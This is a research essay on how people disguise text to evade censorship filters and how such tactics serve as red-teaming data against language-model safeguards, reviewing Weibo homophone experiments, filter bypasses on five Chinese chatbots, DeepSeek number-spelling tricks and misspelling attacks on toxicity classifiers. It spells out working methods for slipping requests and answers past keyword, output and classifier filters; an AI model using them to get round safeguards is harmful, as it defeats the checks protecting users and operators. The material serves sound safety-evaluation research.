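# Human censorship circumvention tactics as red-teaming data for language models

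## How people write around filters, and what guards a language model

Some internet users word their posts so that people can understand them but automated filters miss them. Since the 2000s, users in China have disguised words that platforms block. Elsewhere, users of TikTok and other platforms write in coded wording, called algospeak, to avoid automated moderation.

These habits now matter to people who red-team large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Red teamers target safeguards, which include anything that stops a model from giving or passing harmful content, whether a filter, a separate screening model or the model's own training to refuse. They need many attack texts. Synthetic attacks come from rules, search algorithms or other language models. Collected attacks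 are evasive texts that real users wrote for their own purposes and researchers later gathered. Whether collected attacks are more useful than synthetic ones depends partly on whether a trick that beats a word list has any effect on a language model.

### Keyword filters and the ways around them

A keyword filter checks the characters of a message against a list. On Chinese platforms, software usually checks every post and either removes those containing a listed term or sends them to a human reviewer, according to Batke and Edelson's *II. Service-Level Censorship*. Some terms count only in combination. One censorship worker explained that "concentration camp" is sensitive only when it appears with "Xinjiang". Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) documented that the messaging app WeChat keeps its list on a server and blocks any message containing a listed keyword. Some live-streaming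 apps have stored the list in the app itself, where researchers could take the software apart and read it, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers uncover hidden censorship on Chinese live streaming apps*.

Wherever the list is kept, the filter matches strings. It doesn't process how a word sounds or what it means, so a writer can get past it by changing the string, as long as readers can still work out the original.

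Homophone substitution replaces a blocked word with one that sounds the same or nearly the same. "River crab" (河蟹, *héxiè*) stands in for "harmony" (和谐, *héxié*), a government slogan that users had turned into a joke word for censorship. The two words differ in both characters and in one tone, so a filter that lists only 和谐 misses 河蟹. Mandarin suits this tactic because writers can spell one sound with dozens of characters, so blocking one substitute leaves many others. When filters began blocking "harmony", people moved to "river crab", and some later moved to "aquatic product".

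Character splitting relies instead on how characters look. Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are characters themselves, so a writer can type 强 ("strong") as 弓虽. A reader can put the halves back together, but a computer stores each character as a code number, and the codes for 弓 and 虽 are unrelated to the code for 强.

Romanization replaces Chinese characters with Latin letters. In pinyin, the standard romanization of Mandarin, "harmony" becomes "hexie", and its initials are "hx". Initials keep so little of the word that the reader has to guess it from context. They are also awkward to ban, since a filter that blocks "hx" blocks every other phrase with those initials.

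Readers can understand slang and code names only through shared knowledge. Chinese users called pandemic workers "Big White", after their white coveralls, and English-speaking TikTok users wrote "panini" for "pandemic". A program can list a word's homophones in advance, but it has no rule for deriving "Big White" from a worker in coveralls, so whoever maintains the filter must learn each new term from the people who use it.

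People can hide words from a text-only filter by putting them in an image. A photograph of a handwritten note about a picnic contains no text characters, so the filter has nothing to check.

Platforms have adapted to several of these tactics, so one that worked against a particular filter at a particular time may not work against another filter or at a later date. In 2015, homophones still kept posts online three times longer on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service much like Twitter, but Batke and Edelson report that by 2021 the internet companies Baidu and Tencent were checking for them. By 2017, WeChat's automated image inspection was catching text that users had laid over pictures.

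### Fourteen tactics, as Weibo users see them

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed Weibo users about censorship and how they get around it, and listed 14 tactics. Several replace the word with pinyin, initials, a homophone, an English translation, an emoji or a code name. Others change its written form by putting symbols between the characters, by reversing or shuffling their order, or by using "Martian language", a style that mixes rare lookalike characters, split characters and odd symbols. In three of the tactics, users turn the text into an image, scribble over the image, or rotate or flip it. Another is to publish a harmless post and put the real message in a comment or in the edit history, and the last is satire.

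Respondents considered satire, acronyms and homophones the most effective tactics. Satire differs from the other two because a satirical post may contain only innocuous, unaltered words, so a better list of banned words would not help catch it. A moderator has to work out that the writer means something other than what the post literally says.

Chen and colleagues' list of tactics is a good inventory of what people were doing in 2022, but weak evidence of what worked. The ranking records respondents' opinions, and the researchers did not post disguised texts and count which ones survived. The respondents are also a narrow group. Of 1,346 responses, 526 were valid; 80% of those respondents were women, 70% were aged 18 to 24, and 68% were students. The five researchers drew up the list from their own years on Weibo, so it would omit any tactic that none of them knew. Still, 79% of the respondents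 had experienced censorship themselves, and the survey was censored too. A Chinese survey platform halted it after two days as politically sensitive, and Weibo suspended the accounts of two researchers who shared the link. In July 2022 Weibo announced a campaign against homophones and variant words that spread "bad information".

### What stands between a request and an answer

A request to a chatbot can meet safeguards at three points. First, an input filter checks the message before the model answers. This filter may be a keyword list or a guard classifier, which is a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. Next, the model itself is trained to refuse certain requests. Finally, an output filter checks the answer. Keyword lists, used earlier on forums, are still used for chatbots. According to Batke and Edelson, Chinese chatbots check both the user's words and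 their own for sensitive terms and cut off the chat when they find one. OpenAI (2025) also reported using blocklists, alongside classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection, which looks for abuse afterwards, as safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model. Published scores often cover only one of these layers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its refusal training), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests run on the model without the production classifiers, so an attack that succeeds there might still fail in the product. For example, an output filter checks the answer, so disguising the request doesn't hide anything from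 the filter if the model answers in ordinary words.

An LLM moderator is a language model that judges whether other people's posts break the rules, instead of answering requests for help. OpenAI has released models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. The user supplies a written policy and a text, and the model classifies the text under the policy. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that had gone to humans by June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times* and its unnamed sources.

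Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the newer systems understand fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang, in languages that 98% of people online speak. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that some Meta employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Both sides could be right, since the average over billions of mostly plain posts can improve while the systems handle disguised posts in smaller languages badly.

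### Two conditions for a working disguise

A disguised social media post works when the moderator misses it but human readers understand it. With a chatbot, the intended reader is the model, so whether an evasion tactic transfers depends on whether the model can correctly interpret a disguised request that the safeguard fails to detect.

Many of the tactics rely on human perception. People can read 弓虽 as 强 because the two look alike. A language model receives text as numbered chunks, called tokens, and has to infer the resemblance from what it learned in training. If it fails, the request may get past the filter but produce a useless answer. Conversely, red-teamers sometimes put requests into Base64, a computer encoding that looks like gibberish to people but that a model may be able to decode. Weibo posts are written for people, so a collection of them is unlikely to include Base64.

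Trained refusal complicates things further, because the same model both reads the request and decides whether to refuse it. For an attack to work, the model must understand the request well enough to answer it but fail to recognize that it should refuse. Better reading makes the model more likely to understand the request, which helps the attacker, and more likely to recognize that it should refuse, which helps the defender. It takes an experiment to find out which effect is larger, and the result may differ between tactics. A separate guard classifier gives the attacker a simpler opening, since a small classifier may fail on a spelling that the larger model behind it reads easily.

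Tests of LLM moderators need disguised text that people can still understand. People cannot always understand algospeak, and a program can easily scramble a sentence until neither a person nor a moderator would recognise it. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a benchmark that disguises Chinese text by altering the shapes of its characters, treats a miss as weak evidence about a moderator's robustness when the visible text no longer supports the intended reading. It also distinguishes errors in reading the visible form, recovering the message and making the final judgment. A moderator that recognises that "river crab" means "harmony" but misjudges the post needs a different fix from one that takes the phrase literally.

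Much of what Chinese users disguise is political comment, which a chatbot outside China may have no reason to refuse, so a tester can't paste such a post into a chatbot and count an answer as a safeguard failure. The tactic might still transfer, but the tester has to apply it to content that the safeguard is supposed to stop.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that get past the safeguard. If 30 of 100 disguised requests draw a harmful answer, the ASR is 30%. Each study defines its own test for success, and the choice of test strongly affects the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of ASRs are between unlike quantities. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that depends on a threat model with three components: a criterion for success,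 a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

The easiest way to inflate a success rate is to allow more tries. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A study of disguised requests therefore needs a control that submits the same requests undisguised, the same number of times.

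The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, introduces its own error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single tries the expected result is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Disguised text can lead to such mistakes, since a model that only partly understands a request may give a confused answer, which a judge may misclassify as compliance.

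A system can also achieve a low ASR by blocking everything, so ASR needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless content because it resembles harmful content. For example, a filter that bans "river crab" blocks people sharing recipes as well as dissidents. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

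### What would make one set of attacks better

An adversarial distribution is the mix of attacks, with their frequencies, on which someone tests or trains a safeguard. The frequencies alone can change the verdict. Take two invented safeguards and two invented mixes of the same three tactics:

| Tactic | Share in mix 1 | Share in mix 2 | Safeguard A misses | Safeguard B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
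| Homophones | 70% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Split characters | 10% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Text in images | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

A safeguard's overall miss rate is the sum of each tactic's share of attacks times the safeguard's miss rate for that tactic. On mix 1, safeguard A misses 7% + 6% + 6% = 19% of attacks. On mix 2, the same safeguard misses 2% + 36% + 6% = 44%. Safeguard B misses 29% on mix 1 and 24% on mix 2, so a buyer facing mix 1 would choose A and a buyer facing mix 2 would choose B.

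Which mix is better depends on what it is for. Realism is how closely the mix matches what users send, and it matters most for predicting failures in everyday use. Coverage is the range of tactics. A thousand authentic homophones would still cover only one of the 14 tactics in the Weibo survey. Difficulty is how often the attacks get past current safeguards, and selecting for it can make the mix less realistic. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. This helps find faults, but OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

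Durability is how long an attack keeps working once defenders respond. A fixed set of attacks becomes less effective over time, as homophones did on Chinese platforms. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker uses the safeguard's response to revise it after each failure. OpenAI runs both kinds of test, and a model passes the adaptive one only if it withholds unsafe help on every attempt. Value for training is a separate matter, since a set may expose faults and still teach a safeguard little beyond the exact spellings it contains. Testing on attacks left out of training shows whether the safeguard has learned more than that. OpenAI took half the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. The last consideration is the labour and computing a set requires and, for collected attacks, the risk to the people who wrote them.

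Collected attacks come from real users, but survivorship bias distorts their mix, because the posts a researcher finds online are those that some filter already missed. Suppose users write 1,000 disguised posts in the proportions of mix 1, and safeguard A lets through 70 homophone posts, 60 with split characters and 60 with text in images. Homophones then make up only 37% of what the researcher collects, down from 70% of what users wrote. If the researcher runs the collection through safeguard A again, the miss rate will be 100%, which is useless as an estimate because the safeguard missed only 19% of the original posts.

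The missing posts are hard to recover. The censorship worker in Batke and Edelson's account pointed out that even human reviewers never see what the automated filter has already blocked. By 2012, Weibo was also "camouflaging" some posts, which looked published to their author but were hidden from everyone else. This hides failures from the author as well as the collector, which is another reason to be cautious about users' opinions of what works. A post's survival doesn't prove that its disguise was good, because platforms have commercial reasons to leave engaging posts up, and some disguised posts would have lasted in plain words.

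Data from inside a platform can fill part of the gap by showing failed attempts and retries. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined chats from the online game platform, including messages its filter had masked. After a block, some users spread the message over several consecutive lines, repeating and repairing fragments until the meaning came through. A collection of surviving posts would contain at most the last of those attempts.

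## Keyword filters on Sina Weibo and on Chinese chatbots

Researchers who publish disguised posts themselves, instead of collecting other people's, can count the posts that are removed as well as those that stay up. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert did this on Weibo with homophones generated by algorithm, which delayed removal by a few hours (*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, 2015). Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tried homophones and altered spellings on five Chinese chatbots, whose operators had put similar word filters around a language model (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They eventually got every blocked question they tried past the input and output filters.

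### A user habit turned into an algorithm

Weibo doesn't publish its blocked terms, so Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues inferred them. They took 4,441 posts that the monitoring website Freeweibo listed as censored, and looked for strings of two to four characters that were far more typical of those posts than of 11.7 million ordinary ones. Adding the terms that Freeweibo visitors searched for most gave them 422 probable keywords.

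Their program replaces each keyword with a string that sounds the same apart from tone. Take 政府 (*zhèngfǔ*, "government"). The program splits it into the syllables *zheng* and *fu* and lists the characters with each sound. There are plenty, since the 12,166 characters in the team's Weibo data share only 419 toneless syllables. It then pairs each *zheng* character with each *fu* character and scores the pair by how common its characters are:

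score = *p*(first character) + *p*(second character)

Here *p* is a character's percentile, by frequency, among all characters with the same sound. A pair whose characters rank at the 80th and 70th percentiles would score 150. In the paper's example, three candidates for "government" score 149.94, 139.14 and 136.13, and the final substitute, pronounced *zhèngfū*, has no meaning. The program keeps the 20 highest-scoring candidates and picks one at random each time.

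Common characters are easier to read, and they are also harder to censor because pairs of them often appear by chance in innocent posts. Choosing substitutes at random keeps any one of them from becoming familiar enough to block. Strings of four or five characters rarely occur by chance, so Weibo could ban every homophone of a keyword that long with almost no effect on ordinary users. The program therefore shortens these keywords to two or three characters, which makes them harder to decipher.

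People tend to invent substitutes that mean something. When Weibo blocked the hashtag #MeTooInChina in January 2018, users switched to 米兔 (*mǐ tù*, "rice bunny"), according to AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026). Such phrases are easy to remember but also easy to ban once everyone uses them. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who found human-made aliases more apt and entertaining than machine-made ones, but easier for an automatic decoder to discover. A meaningless string that nobody has used before is therefore more likely to get past a word list than a clever pun.

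### Three times longer, for some of the posts

The researchers chose 608 censored posts, opened 12 new accounts and posted each text twice, once in its original wording and once with the keywords replaced by homophones. For up to 48 hours, they checked every minute which posts another account could still see.

| Outcome | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
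| Weibo later removed the post alone | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared with a blocked or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

The claim that homophones keep posts online three times longer is based on the posts that Weibo removed individually. In that group, the 31 plain posts lasted 1.3 hours on average and the 177 disguised ones lasted 3.94 hours. These averages leave out the 195 plain posts that disappeared with their accounts, so they cover a small and perhaps unusual share of the plain posts. Homophones made posts slightly more likely to be published, but they didn't significantly change how many survived. After two days, 54% of the plain posts and 55% of the disguised ones were still up.

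A few hours can still matter if other users copy a post before Weibo removes it. The experiment couldn't measure copying, because the accounts had no followers. The lack of an audience may also explain why Weibo left up more than half of the plain posts, all of which it had censored before. Another likely reason is that many of the posts concerned old news, since Weibo removed recent posts more often. Weibo would probably remove a popular account's posts about a current scandal faster, with or without homophones.

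### Understanding a post without recovering the word

In the second experiment, 22 native Chinese speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the disguised posts, with three people reading each post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most readers reported no difficulty. But they could name all the original keywords in only 30% of readings, and at least half of them in 60%, even though the researchers accepted partial matches.

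These results are compatible because the rest of a post conveys much of its message. A reader can tell that a post complains about officials without knowing which word the writer hid. But the higher figure is self-reported, and readers who misread a post may not realise it. The instructions also told readers that homophones had replaced some words, a hint that people scrolling through Weibo would not get. On the other hand, a writer's own followers would know more about the topic than these readers did. Two of the three posts that confused most of their readers were about events in 2013, and the program had replaced every important word in them. For a red teamer who needs an exact term, such as a name, to get through, 30% is the more useful figure.

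### The bill for the censors

If Weibo banned the homophones, it would also block innocent posts. To estimate how many, the researchers counted how often the substitutes occurred in their 11.7 million ordinary posts, and found an average of 5,510 matches per keyword. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, which gives

5,510 × (100 million ÷ 11.7 million) ≈ 47,000 false alarms per keyword per day.

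An efficient reviewer reads about 50 posts a minute, so separating coincidental matches from disguised keywords would take more than 15 hours of labour per keyword per day. If Weibo blocked the matches automatically instead, it would remove nearly 20 million posts a day across the 422 keywords, about a fifth of the total.

The 15-hour estimate may be low, because the paper's pseudocode divides each keyword's matches by its number of homophones. The figure therefore appears to cover one typical substitute, and watching for all 20 would take far longer. But the calculation also assumes that the censor has only word lists and people, and software that uses the surrounding text could do some of the sorting. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues mention a 2013 study in which Huang and colleagues automatically traced commonly used aliases back to their originals. Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones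 by 2021, so they had evidently found a practical way to do it.

### Where five chatbots block

Chinese chatbot operators are under official pressure to filter. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires them to check what users type in every conversation and includes a section on keyword libraries.

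Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbots for censorship from 9 to 16 March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Together with three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship. They asked each chatbot every question five times in English, five times in Simplified Chinese and five times in Traditional Chinese, starting a new chat each time. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

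The services blocked questions at three stages. At the input stage, a service rejected the question before searching the web or starting an answer. At the search stage, Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before returning any results, and Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stopped after the results had arrived. At the output stage, a filter withdrew an answer that the model had started or finished. For instance, Qwen's server answered "Who is the leader of China?" with an ordinary paragraph about Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content.

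| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common stage, with its share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | Output, 79% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | Output, 53% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Input, 89% |

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage, it almost always did so in all five runs. Output blocking was much less consistent. Only 29 of the 349 questions blocked at the output stage were blocked in all five runs, because a model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain something the filter catches. Those 29 were mostly questions that are hard to answer without a sensitive term, such as the one about China's leader.

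### Past the filters

The researchers then altered the blocked questions with small spelling changes in English, homophones in Chinese, and word substitutions. This got past the filters for all 41 questions that had met an input block and all 197 that had met an output block. To pass the output filter, the models' answers also had to avoid the sensitive terms, and the models did this while still addressing the questions.

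Every question blocked at input contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own, which is how a keyword list behaves. A filter that assessed the meaning of the whole question would be harder to evade by respelling one name.

The perfect score comes from an adaptive attack, so it means only that every question had at least one disguise that worked. In the Weibo experiment, each post had only one attempt, with a random set of substitutes. Luck may also have helped against the output filters, since many of the questions they blocked sometimes got through unaltered. Luck is a poor explanation for the success against the input filters, which had repeatedly blocked the same questions.

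Blocks at the search stage were harder to avoid. The researchers asked Kimi about "Tank Man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, but scrambled the name. The model worked out the name and searched for it in plain words, which exposed the question to a filter at that stage, and the service blocked the answer. Switching off web search removed the search stage.

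Some of the blocked terms were themselves old ways of evading censorship. "The Song of Grass Mud Horse" triggered DeepSeek's input filter. The grass mud horse is an imaginary animal whose Chinese name sounds like an obscene insult, and Chinese internet users made it a mascot of resistance to censorship. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen all rejected a question in Chinese about the meaning of "May 35th", a way of writing June 4, the date of the 1989 crackdown. Filters evidently come to block slang once it is well known, but a respelling that someone has just made up won't be on any list. Testing these filters on a collection of famous evasions would therefore make them seem more effective than they are.

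### DeepSeek answers spelled with numbers

Ordinary users found the weakness in DeepSeek's output filter before the researchers tested it. The Decoder's *Deepseek's V3 is the latest example of state-controlled censorship in Chinese LLMs* (2024) reported in an update of 29 December 2024 that users got fuller answers about the Tiananmen protests by having the model put periods between letters. In late January 2025, a Reddit user got an answer about Tank Man in which numbers replaced some of the letters, according to the Daily Dot (2025).

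Journalists have also got censored answers from DeepSeek by replacing letters with numbers. For The Spectator Australia's *How to outsmart DeepSeek* (2025), a reporter asked about Winnie the Pooh, a banned nickname for Xi Jinping. DeepSeek began to reply, but a message changing the subject then replaced the text. When numbers were used for letters, the reply stayed on the screen. *Making DeepSeek Speak About Tiananmen* (Hombert, 2025) used a different set of numbers to get an answer about the 1989 protests, so the tactic did not depend on one particular code.

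*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* reports that players use the same kind of spelling, known as leet speak, in their chats. They have to respell their messages themselves, whereas a DeepSeek user could get the model to write whole paragraphs this way with one request.

Spelling words with numbers, such as "n4m3" for "name", resembles Chinese character splitting in that the original remains visible on the page. Hombert, a finance professor, likens it to the Soviet habit of calling the KGB "crocodile". That comparison is looser, because most people can read "n4m3" but nobody can work out what "crocodile" means from the word alone.

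These reports are anecdotes with screenshots. They include no success rate, and people who tried the trick and failed had little reason to post about it. Still, several people reproduced the effect independently, and Ablove and colleagues bypassed the same service's output filter a few weeks later. *How DeepSeek users are forcing the AI to reveal the truth* (Cuthbertson, 2025) quotes a post on the developer blog Promptfoo in which a researcher called DeepSeek's censorship crude and speculated that the company had done the minimum needed to satisfy the authorities.

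### Why the tactic carried over completely

In a chatbot of this kind, the model can read disguised text that the filters mostly miss. It has learned from enormous amounts of text full of misspellings, puns and abbreviations, so it can work out the intended word from context. It can also write in the disguise the user asks for, so the output filter finds no match and the user decodes the reply. A more capable model makes this easier without improving the filter. Trained refusal, covered later, is a different problem for the attacker.

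Timing explains some of the difference from Weibo. A post has to stay up to reach its readers, and Weibo can delete it hours later, whereas a chatbot's answer reaches its only reader as soon as it appears. An evasion that only delays deletion by a few hours on Weibo is therefore enough for a chatbot user.

The operators could make their filters stricter, but Ablove and colleagues point out that a filter has to work fast enough that users are not left waiting for their answers. Banning every plausible homophone would also block a large number of innocent questions, a problem that Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues quantified for Weibo.

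### Restrictions that a disguise leaves in place

Both experiments concerned political censorship. In most cases the chatbots' models were able to answer and would have done so without the filter. Ablove and colleagues did not count a model's own refusals as blocks and left trained refusal outside their study, though they noticed some examples of it. Asked in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials in one of five runs and cited his official dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. So the 41 and 197 successes are poor evidence about requests that a model has been trained to refuse, such as requests for help with a weapon.

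A prompt that gets past the filter may still produce an evasive answer or propaganda, so a red teamer who counts every unblocked answer as a success will overcount. Ablove and colleagues required a response relevant to the question, and an answer repeating the official line could meet that requirement. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of four Chinese models, found that 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English deflected the question by pointing users to official channels or hedging heavily without openly refusing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the user when asked the same questions in Chinese.

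Some of this behaviour comes from the models themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which other models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 picked up its political evasions, which a filter on DeepSeek's website could not cause. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports similar gaps in the downloadable version of Qwen, which people can run without Alibaba's filters. Respelling a word to get it past a keyword list does not undo this training.

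Ablove and colleagues call their results a snapshot and note that all five services had already changed since January 2025. They tested from their university and, in February 2025, from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so users in mainland China may have encountered different filters.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks and suggests fine-tuning models for safety. It also requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. A longer keyword list would make that last requirement harder to meet, which gives operators a reason to rely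 more on training.

At least one Chinese chatbot still withdraws answers after the model has written them. On 17 November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The model found 29 search results and had begun to summarise them when the text vanished and a stock refusal replaced it, saying that the question was beyond its current scope. The wording was much the same as in January 2025. The question was in plain words, so the test does not show whether a respelled answer would have stayed on the screen.

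## Collected and invented spellings compared

A program generated the homophones in the Weibo experiment, while DeepSeek's users came up with number spellings themselves. Researchers have to test both sources on the same safeguard to find out which is better. Le, Lee and colleagues did this with abusive English text in *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022). Readers thought collected misspellings kept the meaning better than invented ones, but neither kind was always better at fooling a classifier. The main Chinese studies each tested only one kind, so differences between their results may come from the spellings, the models or the prompts.

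### Collecting 600,000 misspellings

Le and colleagues wrote ANTHRO, a program that looks for words people have respelled without much changing the sound. They ran it on 18.3 million texts from nine datasets, including Reddit and Wikipedia comments, tweets and search queries. They chose datasets that contained abuse because people often disguise abusive words.

The program first gives every word a code for its sound, based on Soundex, a method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats lookalike characters as letters, so that 0 counts as "o", and it can keep the first two letters instead of one. The program then groups words that have the same code, such as "dirty" and "dirrrty" (both DI630).

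To find respellings of a word, ANTHRO searches the word's group and keeps the forms within a set edit distance, which is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one form into the other. "Dirrrty" is two edits away from "dirty", so ANTHRO keeps it only if the limit is at least two. A looser limit finds more respellings but also more unrelated words. The researchers allowed one edit in their attacks.

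ANTHRO's collection contains more than 600,000 spellings, counting different capitalisations separately. ANTHRO cannot distinguish typing errors from deliberate disguises, so the collection includes both.

### Collected spellings against TextBugger

Le and colleagues mainly compared ANTHRO with TextBugger, a program that invents misspellings by rule, for instance by swapping neighbouring letters. People seldom write most of the misspellings TextBugger produces. Le and colleagues used both programs to generate variants of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for those variants in 34 million news comments. They found 56% of ANTHRO's variants and 7% of TextBugger's.

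Both programs attack a classifier in much the same way. They find the words in a comment that most affect the classifier's output, then replace them one at a time with whichever spelling most reduces its confidence, until it labels the comment harmless. ANTHRO's attacks are therefore partly synthetic, because people wrote the spellings but a program inserts them into the comments.

The targets were BERT and RoBERTa, two language models far smaller than today's, which the researchers had trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. In some tests, a clean-up step removed accents, converted lookalike characters and corrected the spelling before the classifier saw the text. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the three kinds of abuse:

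| Target | TextBugger | ANTHRO | Both sets of spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83% | 75% | 89% |
| BERT with clean-up | 69% | 63% | 83% |
| RoBERTa | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| RoBERTa with clean-up | 64% | 84% | 91% |

TextBugger did better against BERT, and ANTHRO did better against RoBERTa. Capital letters explain part of this difference. People write "democRATs" to make a point, and the version of RoBERTa tested distinguishes capitals while the version of BERT ignores them. Converting everything to lower case would presumably reduce ANTHRO's advantage.

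The success rates of about 83% and 91% in the paper's abstract are for both sets of spellings combined, after clean-up. The combined attack was the strongest in every test, so each set evidently contains useful spellings that the other lacks. But combining the sets also gives the search more candidates to try for each word, and more tries raise the success rate regardless of where the spellings come from.

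Cleaning up the text reduced the success of invented spellings more than that of collected ones. The spelling corrector alone cut TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percentage points on average and ANTHRO's by 7.5. Other rule-based attacks did much worse. VIPER, which adds accents to letters, fooled RoBERTa almost every time, but only 5% to 17% of the time once the accents were removed. A defender may be able to reverse an attack that follows one fixed rule.

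### Which misspellings people preferred

Le and colleagues also took toxic comments that both attacks had altered successfully enough to fool BERT, and showed readers each original beside its two altered versions. The readers, who were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and professional annotators, chose the version that better preserved the meaning and, in a separate task, the one more likely to have been written by a person.

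On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ANTHRO scored 0.82 for meaning with the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.75 with the professionals. For resemblance to human writing, it scored 0.71 and 0.70 respectively. Each score averages only about 50 observations, but all four differences were statistically significant.

The examples show why the readers preferred ANTHRO. It turned "dumb" into "dummb" and "garbage" into "gaarbage", while TextBugger produced "dub" and "garage", which are different words. A classifier that labels "garage" as harmless has arguably made no mistake, so some of TextBugger's successes may be cases in which the attack removed the insult.

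### What a classifier learned from them

Le and colleagues gathered more spellings from a separate set of news comments to see whether collected spellings could improve a classifier. They added a respelled version of each original example to BERT's training data. ANTHRO's average success rate against BERT then fell from 75% to 35%, so training on spellings from one collection helped the classifier handle spellings from another.

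It worked less well against invented spellings. The attack that combined ANTHRO and TextBugger still succeeded on 72% of toxic comments, down from 82%, and on 67% of cyberbullying texts, down from 88%. Another defence, a small network that received only the sound codes, was even better against ANTHRO, limiting its success rate to at most 15%. But the combined attack succeeded against that network on 86% of toxic comments and 92% of cyberbullying texts, because many of TextBugger's misspellings change the sound.

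The experiment does not include a copy of BERT trained on the same number of TextBugger's misspellings. The results therefore show that collected spellings are useful for training, but not whether invented ones would have worked as well.

With the extra training, BERT scored respelled toxic comments more consistently than Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google and Jigsaw. The researchers respelled random words in the comments. As the share of respelled words rose to half, Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while the retrained BERT's stayed fairly steady.

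*NoisyHate* (2023) turned spellings collected from people's online writing into a test set for content moderation models. People also verified the spellings for the dataset. In the published version, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) report that these spellings differ in character from those in algorithm-generated datasets of toxic text, and argue that they could therefore help developers build better detectors. That is plausible, but the difference alone doesn't show that a detector would learn more from the human-written spellings.

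Researchers still use invented spellings, which are easy to produce in bulk. *ContiGuard* (2026) introduced a set of about 38,000 English texts in which a tool had respelled 20% of the words, for example by repeating a letter or inserting a symbol. The set is difficult by design, since it contains only texts that got past detectors such as Llama 3. It also includes harmless texts with the same kinds of respelling, so a detector can't score well by treating every odd spelling as a sign of abuse.

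### Chinese posts disguised by rule

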